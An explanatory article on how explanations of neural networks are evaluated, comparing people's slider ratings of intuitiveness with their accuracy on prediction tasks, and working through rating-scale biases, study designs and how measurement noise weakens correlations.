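# Intuitiveness ratings and task performance as measures of neural network explanations

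## What is being measured when people judge an explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs are useful. A person can read these numbers and still have almost no idea why the network labelled a photograph "beagle" or turned down a loan application. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which produce images, text or scores meant to show people how a network works or why it gave an output. The field is called interpretability or explainable AI (XAI).

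One way to evaluate explanations of a neural network is to ask people whether they find them intuitive, whether they help, and whether they make them trust the system more. Another is to give people a task with right and wrong answers and see whether they do better with the explanation than without it. Asking people takes much less effort, so it is important to know whether their ratings can replace the test.

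### A unit and two ways to picture it

Much of the evidence comes from networks that classify photographs. Such a network passes an image through a stack of layers, and each layer contains many small pattern detectors. A detector scans the whole image and gives one number for every position, which makes a grid of numbers called a channel or feature map. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, call one such channel a unit (CNN stands for convolutional neural network, the design just described). They average the grid to get a single number, the unit's activation, which expresses how strongly the unit responds to the image. If $A[x,y]$ is the unit's value at position $(x,y)$ for an image $I$, and the grid has $N$ positions, then

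$$a(I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} A[x,y].$$

A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to activate a unit of a neural network as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes making one to find out which images strongly activate unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 image classifier also called InceptionV1. The procedure starts from random noise. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, then adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises it. The image is finished after a couple of thousand steps.

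Naively optimizing an image to activate a unit produces fine-grained noise that the unit happens to respond to strongly. Olah and his co-authors suppress this noise by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns robust to those changes survive. They also run the optimization in a transformed colour and frequency space, where noise builds up less easily.

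Natural exemplars are selected from existing photographs, without optimization. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, through the same network, sorted them by a unit's activation and drew from the top of the list. Both procedures look for images with a high $a(I)$, but optimization can use any arrangement of pixels, while selection is limited to the photographs in the collection. Because of this extra freedom, the synthetic images in that study almost always produced activations about ten times as large as the natural ones did.

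For unit 143, a single feature visualization shows eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer might reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, with an added term that pushed them to differ. Some of these had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, so fur texture was the better guess. The natural exemplars were broadly consistent with this and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Someone who saw only the first image could have found it entirely intuitive and still been wrong about the unit.

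Researchers disagree about whether optimized images or photographs are more informative. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates what causes a unit's activation from what merely accompanies it. Photographs of dogs, for example, contain fur, but also eyes, collars and lawns. They grant that photographs show more variety and can cover the whole range of activations, not just the extreme. Borowski and colleagues worry that the constraints that make feature visualizations look meaningful are human design choices and may not reflect what the unit is selective for. Some units have no simple description under either method, such as unit 55 in a later layer of GoogLeNet, which responds to cats, foxes and cars.

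### What people report

A self-report is any measure based on asking people for their own view. Five kinds recur in this literature, and they are easy to confuse because a person who likes an explanation may well rate it highly on all five.

Borowski and colleagues collected intuitiveness ratings by having participants move a slider to show how intuitive they found a unit's feature visualizations as an explanation of its natural exemplars. For this rating, participants judge how well two sets of pictures fit together, and they do not have to use the explanation afterwards.

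People who call an explanation helpful are saying that it helped them understand or do something. In practice, helpfulness and intuitiveness are not always kept separate. The appendix of the same study describes the intuitiveness trials as a way to measure participants' impression of how helpful the images are, although the slider ran from "not intuitive" to "intuitive". Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked participants a more pointed question, "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?", with answers from 1 to 7. They told participants to give high ratings whenever the explanation revealed the model's reasons, even if the prediction was wrong.

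Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They distinguish it from goodness, which independent researchers judge with a checklist, outside any context of use. Their satisfaction questionnaire asks users, for example, whether an explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful to their goals. To test whether good explanations score higher than bad ones, they had eight students and junior researchers rate texts on topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasts. Experts had written the good versions, while the bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Good texts averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters this large difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even a significant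 result would have shown only that people notice a bad explanation, since nobody in the test had to use what they had read.

Trust is mostly a view of the system, and the explanation is one influence on it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) therefore uses one questionnaire with eight items on satisfaction with the explanation and another with subscales for trust and distrust. Researchers can also infer trust by observing how much people rely on a system, but *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field, notes that trust measures generally depend on people's own reflection. Hoffman and colleagues want trust to be appropriate. More trust is not always better, since an explanation would do harm if it made people trust a faulty system.

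A confidence rating is narrower than the rest because it concerns a person's own answer rather than the explanation. On each trial, the person rates how sure they are of the answer they just gave, for example on a scale from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident). Researchers can then compare the rating directly with whether the answer was right.

### What people can do

Task performance is how accurately people use an explanation to complete a task that has a checkable answer. Two of the standard tasks come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017).

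In forward simulation, people predict what a model or unit will do on a given input. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, including its mistakes. Hase and Bansal point out that a participant can score well without understanding anything, because some explanations contain the answer. LIME, a widely used method, lists the words or attributes with the most weight in a prediction, but it also displays the predicted probability, which a participant can copy. Hase and Bansal therefore had people study 16 explained examples and then predict the model's output on different inputs, with the examples out of sight.

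The other shortcut is to ignore the model and answer the underlying question. One of Hase and Bansal's models classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right about 81% of the time. A participant who named each review's true sentiment would have matched the model about 81% of the time without knowing how the model worked. Hase and Bansal balanced the test so that the model was right on half the items, which reduces that strategy's accuracy to 50%.

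In counterfactual simulation, people predict how a model's output changes when an input they have seen is altered. In one example from Hase and Bansal, the model had classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants saw the review, its classification and an explanation, then an edited version that replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes. They predicted how the model would classify the edited version, which it also classified as positive. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the idea to single units. They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different patch in each, and asked participants which copy would activate the unit more.

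Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a harder task than predicting the effect of a given edit, in which people say what must change to produce a desired output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses this harder version, asking users to alter an attribute of a case so that the model's prediction changes, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the prediction version to explanations of language models. Finding an edit that works takes a different skill from judging someone else's edit, so scores from the two versions should not be compared.

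A study that tests people's predictions must also choose which model's outputs count as correct. Many explanation methods fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour and show people the simpler model. *Rules or Weights?* distinguishes users whose predictions agree with the AI from those whose predictions agree with the simpler model. If the simpler model approximates the network poorly, a person can learn the explanation perfectly and still mispredict the network.

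Making decisions with a model's help is a different task from predicting its outputs, because the decisions are judged against the facts. When a doctor uses a diagnostic system, the test is whether the diagnosis is right. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* treats performance as a joint achievement of the person and the system, measured by whether they do better with the explanation than without it. Good simulation does not guarantee good decisions, since a doctor might predict every output of the system and still not know which ones to overrule.

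### Two images and a baseline

Borowski and colleagues tested forward simulation with a two-alternative forced choice, a format from experimental psychology. A participant sees reference images for one unit, which are feature visualizations in some blocks of trials and natural exemplars in others. The participant also sees two new photographs and must pick the one that activates the unit strongly; the other activates it very weakly. Participants cannot pass, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

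People can do this task without knowing what an activation is. The experimenters told lay participants that the reference images were a computer program's "favourite images" and asked which of the two new images would also be a favourite. Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, because they wanted an upper bound on how helpful the reference images could be. High accuracy on this task therefore does not mean that people could distinguish two photographs with similar activations.

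However, chance is often the wrong baseline, because people can sometimes guess well without an explanation. In the patch-covering experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues gave one group no reference images, and that group still got 60% right. Participants could have assumed, for instance, that a patch over the main object matters more than a patch of blue sky. People with feature visualizations scored about 67%, which is 17 points above chance but only 7 above the group without them. In the easier task of Borowski and colleagues, participants without reference images did only about as well as chance. Performance without the images therefore depends on the task, and experimenters have to measure it each time. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which reuses the patch-covering task for a newer visualization method, also includes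 a control group with no visualizations.

Hase and Bansal instead used participants as their own baseline. Participants predicted the model's outputs, received explanations, then predicted again on the same items, and the change in accuracy was the estimated effect of the explanations. This removes differences between groups, but predicting the same items a second time might by itself improve accuracy a little, which a separate control group would have shown.

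Self-reports have no comparable zero point, because nobody knows how a person who saw no explanation would rate it. People may also use the scale differently, so two people with the same opinion of an explanation could rate it 5 and 4 out of 7.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how close they come to real use.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts the intended users to work on the real task, or a part of it: doctors making diagnoses, say. It is the most direct evidence and the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison, namely how much explanations written by other people would have helped.
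- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps real people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. The simulation tasks belong here, and so do all the experiments on units described above.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. Researchers pick a formal property as a stand-in for quality, such as how few attributes an explanation mentions, and compute it. The result is only as good as the evidence, from earlier studies with people, that the property matters.

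Their list of human-grounded experiments includes "binary forced choice", which is easy to confuse with the image task. People see two explanations and choose the one they think is better. This choice is a preference with no correct answer, so it counts here as a self-report. A study can therefore have hundreds of people choose between two options on every trial and still measure only their opinions.

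Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that the claim match the type of evaluation, so a claim that a method helps doctors should be tested with doctors. By the same rule, a high intuitiveness rating supports the claim that people find a method intuitive, but concluding that the method helps them requires a link between the two. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good and satisfying explanations let users form an accurate picture of the system, which lets them trust it appropriately and perform well with it. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, are more doubtful, and treat perceived and actual helpfulness as separate dimensions of quality that can differ. Experiments can address this disagreement by testing whether people who find an explanation method intuitive also use it accurately.

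## How are slider ratings of intuitiveness collected?

Testing whether intuitive explanations are also useful requires a measure of intuitiveness that does not depend on how well people use the explanations. Borowski and colleagues measured this in "intuitiveness trials", in which participants used a slider to rate how intuitive a unit's feature visualizations were as an explanation of its natural exemplars. The computer recorded the slider's position as a number from −100 (not intuitive, at the left end) to +100 (intuitive, at the right end).

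Each rating covers all the synthetic images and all the photographs, so participants have to decide for themselves how to weigh a partial match. Suppose the synthetic images show fur and the photographs all show dogs, except for one that shows a spoon. One participant might ignore the spoon, while another might move the slider well to the left.

In the intuitiveness trials, participants get no feedback and see no reference images that activate the unit as weakly as possible. In the image-choice task, they learn the correct answer after each trial, and they also see these weakly activating images in Experiment I and half of the conditions of Experiment II.

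### Three units, rated by everyone

All participants rated the same three GoogLeNet units in random order: unit 43 in an early layer (mixed3a), unit 504 in a middle layer (mixed4b) and unit 17 in a late layer (mixed5b). The three units cover much of the network's depth. Early layers generally respond to stripes, colours and textures, and late layers to objects or their parts.

In Experiment I, ten participants, all familiar with convolutional neural networks, gave ratings before the main task. In Experiment II, 23 participants (ten experts and 13 lay people) gave ratings before and after the task. Experiment I produced 30 ratings and Experiment II produced 138, which is little data by the standards of survey research.

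Borowski and colleagues used different units for the image-choice trials than for the rating trials, so that participants could not carry over what they had learned from one to the other. No unit therefore has both an intuitiveness rating and an accuracy score. One could check whether people who gave high ratings were also more accurate, but not whether they predicted better on the units they found intuitive. Participants also never rated the natural exemplars themselves as explanations, so the slider ratings can't be used to compare photographs with synthetic images.

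It is unclear how Borowski and colleagues chose the three units. The main text of their appendix says they hand-picked them from the units that Olah and colleagues had displayed as interpretable, which in theory allowed the highest possible ratings, but a table caption in the same appendix describes the units in the intuitiveness trials as randomly chosen. The text is probably right, since it names the units and gives a reason for picking them, whereas the caption uses one phrase to cover these trials along with the practice and attention-check trials. A neutral rating of random units would reflect how intuitive ordinary feature visualizations are, but a neutral rating of hand-picked units would be a worse result for the method, because ordinary units would presumably do no better.

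### A neutral average and a wide spread

The average ratings were close to neutral because participants gave very different ratings to the same pictures, and the high and low ratings roughly cancelled out. It would be misleading to conclude that people found the images neither intuitive nor unintuitive, since many individuals did have a view.

In Experiment II, the ratings were slightly higher after the main task than before it. The increase was statistically significant for only one of the three units, unit 504 (p < .001). If ratings had no tendency to rise or fall, a change at least this consistent would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. Testing three units makes a false positive more likely, but the result would remain significant after correcting for this.

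The reason for the rise is less clear. Between the two ratings, each participant completed 160 image-choice trials, half of them with synthetic reference images, and saw the correct answer after every trial. Participants may have become better at reading feature visualizations, or they may have got used to how strange these images look. They were also seeing unit 504 for the second time. The experiment had no control group that rated the units twice without doing the task in between, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Getting used to the style would probably have raised the ratings of all three units, so the lack of a clear rise for the other two counts a little against that explanation. With 23 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed small increases for those two.

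Borowski and colleagues also interviewed participants afterwards. Their impressions were as mixed as the ratings. Some synthetic images seemed intuitive, and others did not correspond to any concept they could understand. Four participants said that their first "gut feeling" about the images was more reliable, and a few found the synthetic images exhausting to understand. Someone could trust their instinct about the images and still find them tiring to study, and would then have no obvious place to put the slider.

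Three participants said that the weakly activating reference images were important to their decisions. The intuitiveness trials left those images out, so people rated a less informative display than the one they used in Experiment I's main task.

### What a slider adds to a five- or seven-point scale

A slider is a version of the visual analogue scale, in which people mark a position on a line with a label at each end. Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016) trace the scale to 1921, when two researchers proposed it as a way for factory foremen to rate their workers (*The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders and Visual Analogue Scales*). It lets people express finer differences than a five- or seven-point scale allows, and its continuous numbers suit more statistical tests.

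People use the extra positions a slider offers. In a web experiment by Funke and Reips, some participants answered on five-point scales and others on visual analogue scales with 250 gradations. Those with the finer scales adjusted their answers more often to make them more precise. The finer scales did not change the average ratings, slow participants down or make more of them quit.

Dragging a handle seems to work less well than clicking on a line. *Sliders, visual analogue scales, or buttons*, an experiment with computers, tablets and phones, found that sliders produced lower average scores and more missing answers than buttons, and that drag-and-drop sliders performed worse than point-and-click scales. In *Sliders for the Smart*, Funke, Reips and Thomas (2011) had 779 people rate two product ideas with either a seven-position slider or seven buttons. About 5% of the slider group quit during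 the experiment, compared with fewer than 1% of the button group, and the slider group took 35 seconds on average, compared with 16 for the button group. The data are from 2001, and the slider needed a Java program that may have been slow to load, so the delay could be smaller today. Dropout and delay matter little in a supervised laboratory study with three ratings per session, so the more important question for Borowski and colleagues is whether the slider changed the answers.

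**Starting position.** A slider's handle usually has a starting position. If that position is a valid answer, the researcher cannot distinguish a participant who chose it from one who skipped the question. *Where Should I Start?* reports four web survey experiments. On 101-point sliders, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started there. On 7- and 21-point scales, the starting position had no consistent effect. *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) also found that the starting position affected answers in two large surveys of students at the University of Trento.

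Dragging may be part of the reason slider ratings fall near the starting point. *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025) describes ten experiments by the marketing researchers Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav with nearly 23,000 participants. People who dragged a slider gave answers closer to the starting point than people who clicked buttons. Asked how well "I am bossy" described them on a scale from 1 to 8, slider users averaged 3.77 and button users 4.02. When the slider started on the right, slider users gave answers closer to the right end. Brucks and Levav think people form their judgment while they drag, so they pay more attention to the options they pass first.

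Borowski and colleagues do not say where the slider's handle started in their trials. Their slider had a continuous scale from −100 to +100, which resembles the 101-point scales more than the coarse ones, so the starting position could well have mattered. A handle that started at zero would have pulled ratings towards zero and made the average look more neutral than people's opinions were. This pull could not have produced the wide spread of ratings, which would probably have been wider without it. One remedy is to hide the handle until the participant clicks on the line, but in *Where Should I Start?* this left relatively more answers missing on 101-point scales.

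The labels at the ends of the slider are often the only definition of the scale that participants get. Borowski and colleagues used "not intuitive" and "intuitive", and they treat a rating of zero, the midpoint, as neutral. But "not intuitive" can mean that an explanation has no intuitive appeal, and then the midpoint would mean "moderately intuitive", a mildly favourable answer. A left label such as "very confusing" would have made the midpoint easier to interpret.

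The ends of a slider also influence the answers in between. Thomas, Kyung and colleagues (2019), in *Slider Scale or Text Box*, found that people who set a payment with a slider judged the amount against both ends of the range, while people who typed a number judged it only against the start. A rater deciding how far "intuitive" is from the current position makes a similar comparison, though about an opinion rather than a payment. Some people skip the comparison. Brucks and Levav noticed participants "whipping" the handle straight to one end, apparently because they already knew they wanted an extreme answer.

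Matejka and colleagues asked about 2,000 people to use a slider to rate how black shades of grey were. The shades were evenly spaced from white to black, so unbiased answers should have spread evenly along the slider. With five tick marks on the line, the middle position received more than 5.5 times as many answers as an even spread would have given it. Making the marks fainter hardly helped, and answers still clustered slightly in the middle when the line had no marks. A tick at zero on an intuitiveness slider would therefore probably produce extra ratings of zero, whatever people thought of the images.

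A slider rating of +43 looks more precise than a 5 out of 7, but people cannot place the handle that precisely. Matejka and colleagues also asked participants to mark given percentages on a slider. When the line had labels at every quarter, people aiming for 69% landed 2.9 percentage points too low on average, which is almost six points on a scale from −100 to +100. Someone rating intuitiveness has no exact number to aim for, so their ratings are likely to be less consistent. Displaying the current number next to the handle allows more exact placement, but it also draws people to round values, as both Matejka and colleagues and Maineri and colleagues found. A difference of three or four points between two ratings is too small to interpret safely.

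### The same opinion, different numbers

People also differ in how much of the scale they use. Some save the ends for extraordinary cases and others go there readily. A simple model makes the effect clear. Let $q$ be a person's opinion of an explanation, from −1 (not at all intuitive) to +1 (completely intuitive). The rating is

$$r = c + s\,q,$$

where $c$ is where the person puts an explanation they feel neutral about and $s$ is how far they move the slider to express a strong opinion.

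Suppose Mira and Tom have the same opinion of each of three units. Mira puts neutral cases at zero and uses the whole scale ($c = 0$, $s = 100$). Tom puts them slightly higher and avoids the extremes ($c = 10$, $s = 25$). The table also converts their ratings to a seven-point scale by dividing the slider into seven equal parts.

| Unit | Shared opinion $q$ | Mira's slider | Tom's slider | Mira, 7-point | Tom, 7-point |
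|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +80 | +30 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +10 | 4 | 4 |
| C | −0.6 | −60 | −5 | 2 | 4 |

A researcher who looked only at unit A would conclude that Mira found it much more intuitive than Tom did, although they agree completely. A seven-point scale has the same problem and also loses Tom's distinction between B and C. The slider keeps that distinction, which is its main advantage for people whose ratings stay near the middle.

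One common correction is to subtract each person's average rating and divide by the spread of their ratings. Mira and Tom then get the same scores, about 1.28, −0.12 and −1.16. However, the correction removes any sign of whether a person finds feature visualizations intuitive in general, which is what Borowski and colleagues wanted to know. It would also exaggerate the differences between the ratings of someone who really thought the three units were nearly alike. And three ratings per person are too few to estimate anyone's rating habits with much confidence.

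Comparing a person's ratings before and after the task cancels out $c$, as long as the person's habits stay the same, but it doesn't remove $s$. If Mira's and Tom's opinions of a unit both improved by 0.2, her rating would rise by 20 points and his by 5. Borowski and colleagues tested the changes with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks changes by size, so Mira's would count for more than Tom's.

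The wide spread in their results could come partly from such habits and partly from real disagreement about the images. With one slider response per unit and session, there is no good way to tell how much comes from each.

### What raters may mean by "intuitive"

Participants had to decide for themselves what makes an explanation intuitive, and there are at least four reasonable interpretations. Even two people who use the slider the same way may therefore be answering different questions.

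A rater may use a high rating to mean that the images are *familiar*. Someone who works with feature visualizations has seen hundreds of them and knows what a distorted dog's face looks like in this style, while a lay participant may see only swirls of colour. Experts could therefore give higher ratings without understanding the unit any better.

Another rater may mean that the match is *easy* to see. For example, it takes no effort to connect striped synthetic images with photographs of zebras. The participants who called the synthetic images exhausting meant that the connection was hard to see, although they may still have worked it out.

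"Intuitive" can also mean *plausible*, meaning the rater thinks a network could well contain such a detector. That judgement depends on what the rater already believes about networks. Someone who expects networks to recognise objects as people do will find a dog-head detector plausible, and may doubt one that responds to the texture shared by fur and a spoon. That preference would lead to the wrong answer for unit 143, discussed above.

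Finally, the rater may mean that the images are *useful*, because they expect to be able to pick out other photographs that activate the unit. Of the four meanings, only this one is a prediction of task performance. A rater who means this before the main task is guessing, since they have not yet tried to use a feature visualization in that task.

Borowski and colleagues also interpret the ratings in more than one way. They call them a measure of helpfulness in their appendix, but report them under a heading about interpretability. In their discussion, they answer a question about how much people trust explanations by presenting the ratings as impressions of how reasonable the visualizations are. They note that Hase and Bansal's participants also varied greatly in their ratings, but those participants answered a more specific question about the system's reasons, so the shared variation does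 not show that the two studies measured the same opinion.

Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by telling raters which meaning to use, or by having them rate ease, plausibility and expected usefulness on separate sliders. With separate ratings, researchers could check whether people who seem to disagree about intuitiveness are judging different things, and which ratings, if any, correlate with good task performance.

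### Inferring intuitiveness from speed and accuracy

Researchers can also avoid the word and infer intuitiveness from behaviour. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed measuring intuitive understanding by the rate at which people reproduce a model's predictions, accounting for both speed and accuracy. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, applied the idea to images. They assume that people follow an intuitive explanation without much thought, so their decisions should be fast and accurate.

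Biessmann and Refiano recruited 62 participants online and asked them to decide whether a face looked angry or happy. Participants saw only the pixels that an explanation method had scored as most important to a neural network's prediction. Each face appeared ten times in a row, starting with 5% of its pixels and ending with 60%, and participants could answer "I don't know". Biessmann and Refiano compared the plain gradient, layerwise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, three methods that score pixels by working backwards from the network's output. With five faces for each emotion, every participant gave 300 answers.

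The three methods ranked clearly by accuracy, with guided backpropagation first, layerwise relevance propagation second and the plain gradient last. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. Once more than 45% were visible, participants recognised the emotion reliably with all three.

Speed was much harder to interpret, because a fast answer could mean that the person had understood at once or had given up. Participants answered quickly when almost everything was hidden, because they could see that there was no point in trying. They slowed down at around 15%, where the task was difficult but possible, and sped up again once they had recognised the emotion and could keep clicking the same button. The study ranked the three methods by accuracy, so what it described as interpretability was in practice task performance.

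Biessmann and Refiano measured performance by scoring people's answers against the emotion actually shown, not against the network's output. The network classified emotions poorly, with average precision and recall of only 0.59. A method could do well by leaving the mouth and eyes visible, even if it gave people a poor idea of how the network reached its answers.

Biessmann and Refiano examined cases where the network was wrong. With few pixels visible, participants who saw guided backpropagation tended to give the same wrong answer as the network more often than participants who saw the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano take this as a danger of intuitive explanations, which people may follow too readily. Part of the effect may simply be that these participants chose "I don't know" less often and so had more chances to be wrong.

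This approach has advantages over the slider. Participants do not have to interpret the word "intuitive", their habits in using a scale do not matter, and 300 answers per person give a steadier estimate than three. But because accuracy is part of the definition, an explanation that seems obvious to people and leads them to wrong answers would count as unintuitive. Researchers who use this definition cannot test whether intuitive explanations improve accuracy, because the definition guarantees that they do. They can test this with the slider, because participants can give an explanation the highest rating and then fail the task.

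## What would show that ratings track performance?

A researcher who has both slider ratings and accuracy scores still has to decide what to compare with what. "Ratings track performance" can mean four different things:

1. People are more accurate with the explanation methods that get higher ratings.
2. Within one method, people make better predictions about the units whose explanations get higher ratings.
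3. People who give higher ratings are more accurate than people who give lower ones.
4. A given person is right more often on the trials they rate higher.

These are claims about methods, units, people and trials, and each matters for a different decision. The claim about methods matters to someone choosing between feature visualizations and natural exemplars. The claim about units matters to someone who already has thousands of feature visualizations and wants to know which ones to believe. The claim about people matters to a team that wants to know whether its most enthusiastic users are also its most competent. The claim about trials matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on their own feeling of having understood.

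One claim can be true while another is false. In the invented example below, Ana and Ben rate two methods' explanations of two units on a scale from −100 to +100, then answer many prediction questions about each unit.

| | Ana's rating | Ana's accuracy | Ben's rating | Ben's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P, unit 1 | 0 | 75% | +30 | 75% |
| Method P, unit 2 | +20 | 65% | +50 | 65% |
| Method Q, unit 1 | +40 | 95% | +70 | 95% |
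| Method Q, unit 2 | +60 | 85% | +90 | 85% |

The claim about methods holds, because method Q has a higher average rating (+65 against +25) and higher accuracy (90% against 70%). The claim about units fails, because both people rate unit 2 higher than unit 1 under either method but are 10 percentage points less accurate on it. The claim about people also fails, because Ben rates everything 30 points higher than Ana does but is equally accurate.

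Now suppose each rating applies to every question in its row. Ana is right on 90% of the questions she rated +40 or higher and on 70% of the others. The claim about trials therefore holds for her, but only because she saw both methods. If she had seen only method P, she would have done better on the questions she rated lower than on those she rated higher.

In these numbers, people understand the higher-rated units less well, yet the correlation across all eight pairs is about .50. (A correlation, written $r$, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two measures have no linear relation.) A researcher who calculated only that correlation could easily conclude, wrongly, that people understand the higher-rated units better.

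Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found a similar pattern in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They gave crowd workers the image-choice task for 767 units from nine networks, and asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 3 with every answer. In every network where they tested both kinds of image, people were more confident and more accurate with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations. With natural exemplars, people's most confident answers were right more often than their least confident ones for almost all the networks. With feature visualizations, this was true for two networks at most. So confidence was higher for the method that gave higher accuracy, but when people used feature visualizations, it mostly didn't show which of their answers were more likely to be right.

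Even the positive result for natural exemplars does not fully establish the claim about trials, because the comparison pooled all participants' answers. If skilled participants are generally more confident, confident answers will be right more often even when no participant can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

The four claims also differ in how much data a study provides for them. An experiment with two methods has only two data points for the claim about methods, however many people take part. If ratings and accuracy were unrelated, the better-rated method would still be more accurate half the time.

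Schuff and colleagues compared 15 question-answering systems, ten real and five artificial. After every question, their 75 crowdworkers rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. They rated the system's usability and their own mental effort only once, at the end, so those two ratings cannot support claims about individual questions. Each participant also saw only one system, and each system had only five raters, so a system could have received high ratings because its raters happened to be generous.

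### Scores and gains

The score is people's accuracy with an explanation, and the gain is how much that accuracy improves on the no-explanation baseline. Ratings can track one without the other. Suppose people predict one unit with 85% accuracy by common sense and 88% with a feature visualization, and another unit with 52% and 75%. If they rate the first unit's visualization higher, ratings track the score but not the gain, which is 3 points for the first unit and 23 for the second. Raters may well prefer the first visualization because it agrees with what they would have guessed anyway.

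*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 174 participants predicted which of two images would activate a unit more strongly, some without seeing any visualizations. Those who saw visualizations made with the standard method of Olah and colleagues did not do significantly better than those who saw none. Participants could have rated these visualizations highly and scored reasonably well, and the experiment would still have found no reliable gain from seeing them.

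In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a study of written explanations, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) show how differently self-reports can relate to a level and to a gain. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model (LLM) that can read images, write a short text explaining each of seven charts. The charts were of the kind that explanation methods produce, such as a bar chart of the factors behind a predicted heart attack. In August 2026, 128 people saw all seven charts with the texts and all seven without them, in random order. After each chart they rated statements such as "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5.

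With the texts, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful reported more understanding overall (r = .32), but their perceived understanding had not risen more than other participants' (r = −.01, p = .89). They also reported more trust overall (r = .28), but the correlation between helpfulness ratings and the gain in trust was not statistically significant (r = .10).

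One likely reason is that people have different rating habits, as Mira and Tom did. People who give high answers to every question raise the correlation between helpfulness and overall understanding, but this habit mostly cancels out of the gain.

Participants who reported little understanding without the texts gained the most from them, while those who already answered 5 could not go any higher. Frequent users of explanation tools reported more understanding overall (r = .38) but gained less (r = −.23).

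However, Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the charts. Every outcome in these correlations is a self-report, so the study cannot show whether helpfulness ratings track a gain in accuracy. There is reason to doubt that they do, since the ratings did not even track the gain in people's own sense of understanding. The correlations also concern differences between people, so they leave open whether the charts with the texts rated most helpful produced the largest gains.

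### How noise weakens a correlation

A weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. If each unit's accuracy score is based on only a few answers, chance will raise some scores and lower others. The scores will then correlate less strongly with the ratings than people's true ability to predict the units would.

Statisticians describe this with reliability, the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences. A reliability of 1 means no noise, and 0 means nothing but noise. When the noise in the ratings is independent of the noise in the accuracy scores,

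$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{ratings}} \times R_{\text{accuracy}}},$$

where $R$ stands for the reliability of each measure.

An experiment might have 10 answers per unit and an average accuracy of 82%, which is the accuracy Borowski and colleagues found with feature visualizations. This example also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, meaning that they typically lie about that far from the average. In a pilot for their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found standard deviations of 15 points, but those include noise. The second is that the average ratings have a reliability of .7. Ten raters would reach about that if the correlation between any two raters' ratings were only .2.

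If people answer correctly on a unit with probability $p$, the variance that luck adds to the average of 10 answers is $p(1-p)/10$. Averaged over all the units, this comes to

$$\frac{0.82 \times 0.18 - 0.10^2}{10} \approx 0.0138.$$

The term $0.10^2$ is there because the units differ in $p$, which makes the average of $p(1-p)$ slightly smaller than its value at 82%. The real differences between units have a variance of $0.10^2 = 0.01$, so luck contributes more to the scores than the units do. The reliability of accuracy is

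$$R_{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.0138} \approx .42.$$

Even if the true correlation between ratings and accuracy were a perfect 1, the expected correlation in the data would be only

$$1 \times \sqrt{.7 \times .42} \approx .54.$$

A correlation of .54 would look "moderate" only because of noise. Collecting more answers per unit reduces that noise, as the next table shows under the same two assumptions. The last column gives the number of units a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .5 at the usual threshold of p = .05.

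| Answers per unit | Reliability of accuracy | A true correlation of 1 appears as | A true correlation of .5 appears as | Units needed to detect the .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .42 | .54 | .27 | about 105 |
| 30 | .69 | .69 | .35 | about 63 |
| 100 | .88 | .78 | .39 | about 49 |

Collecting more task answers eventually helps little, because the ratings are still noisy. If the ratings have a reliability of .7, even a perfect relation between ratings and performance would appear as a correlation of at most about .84.

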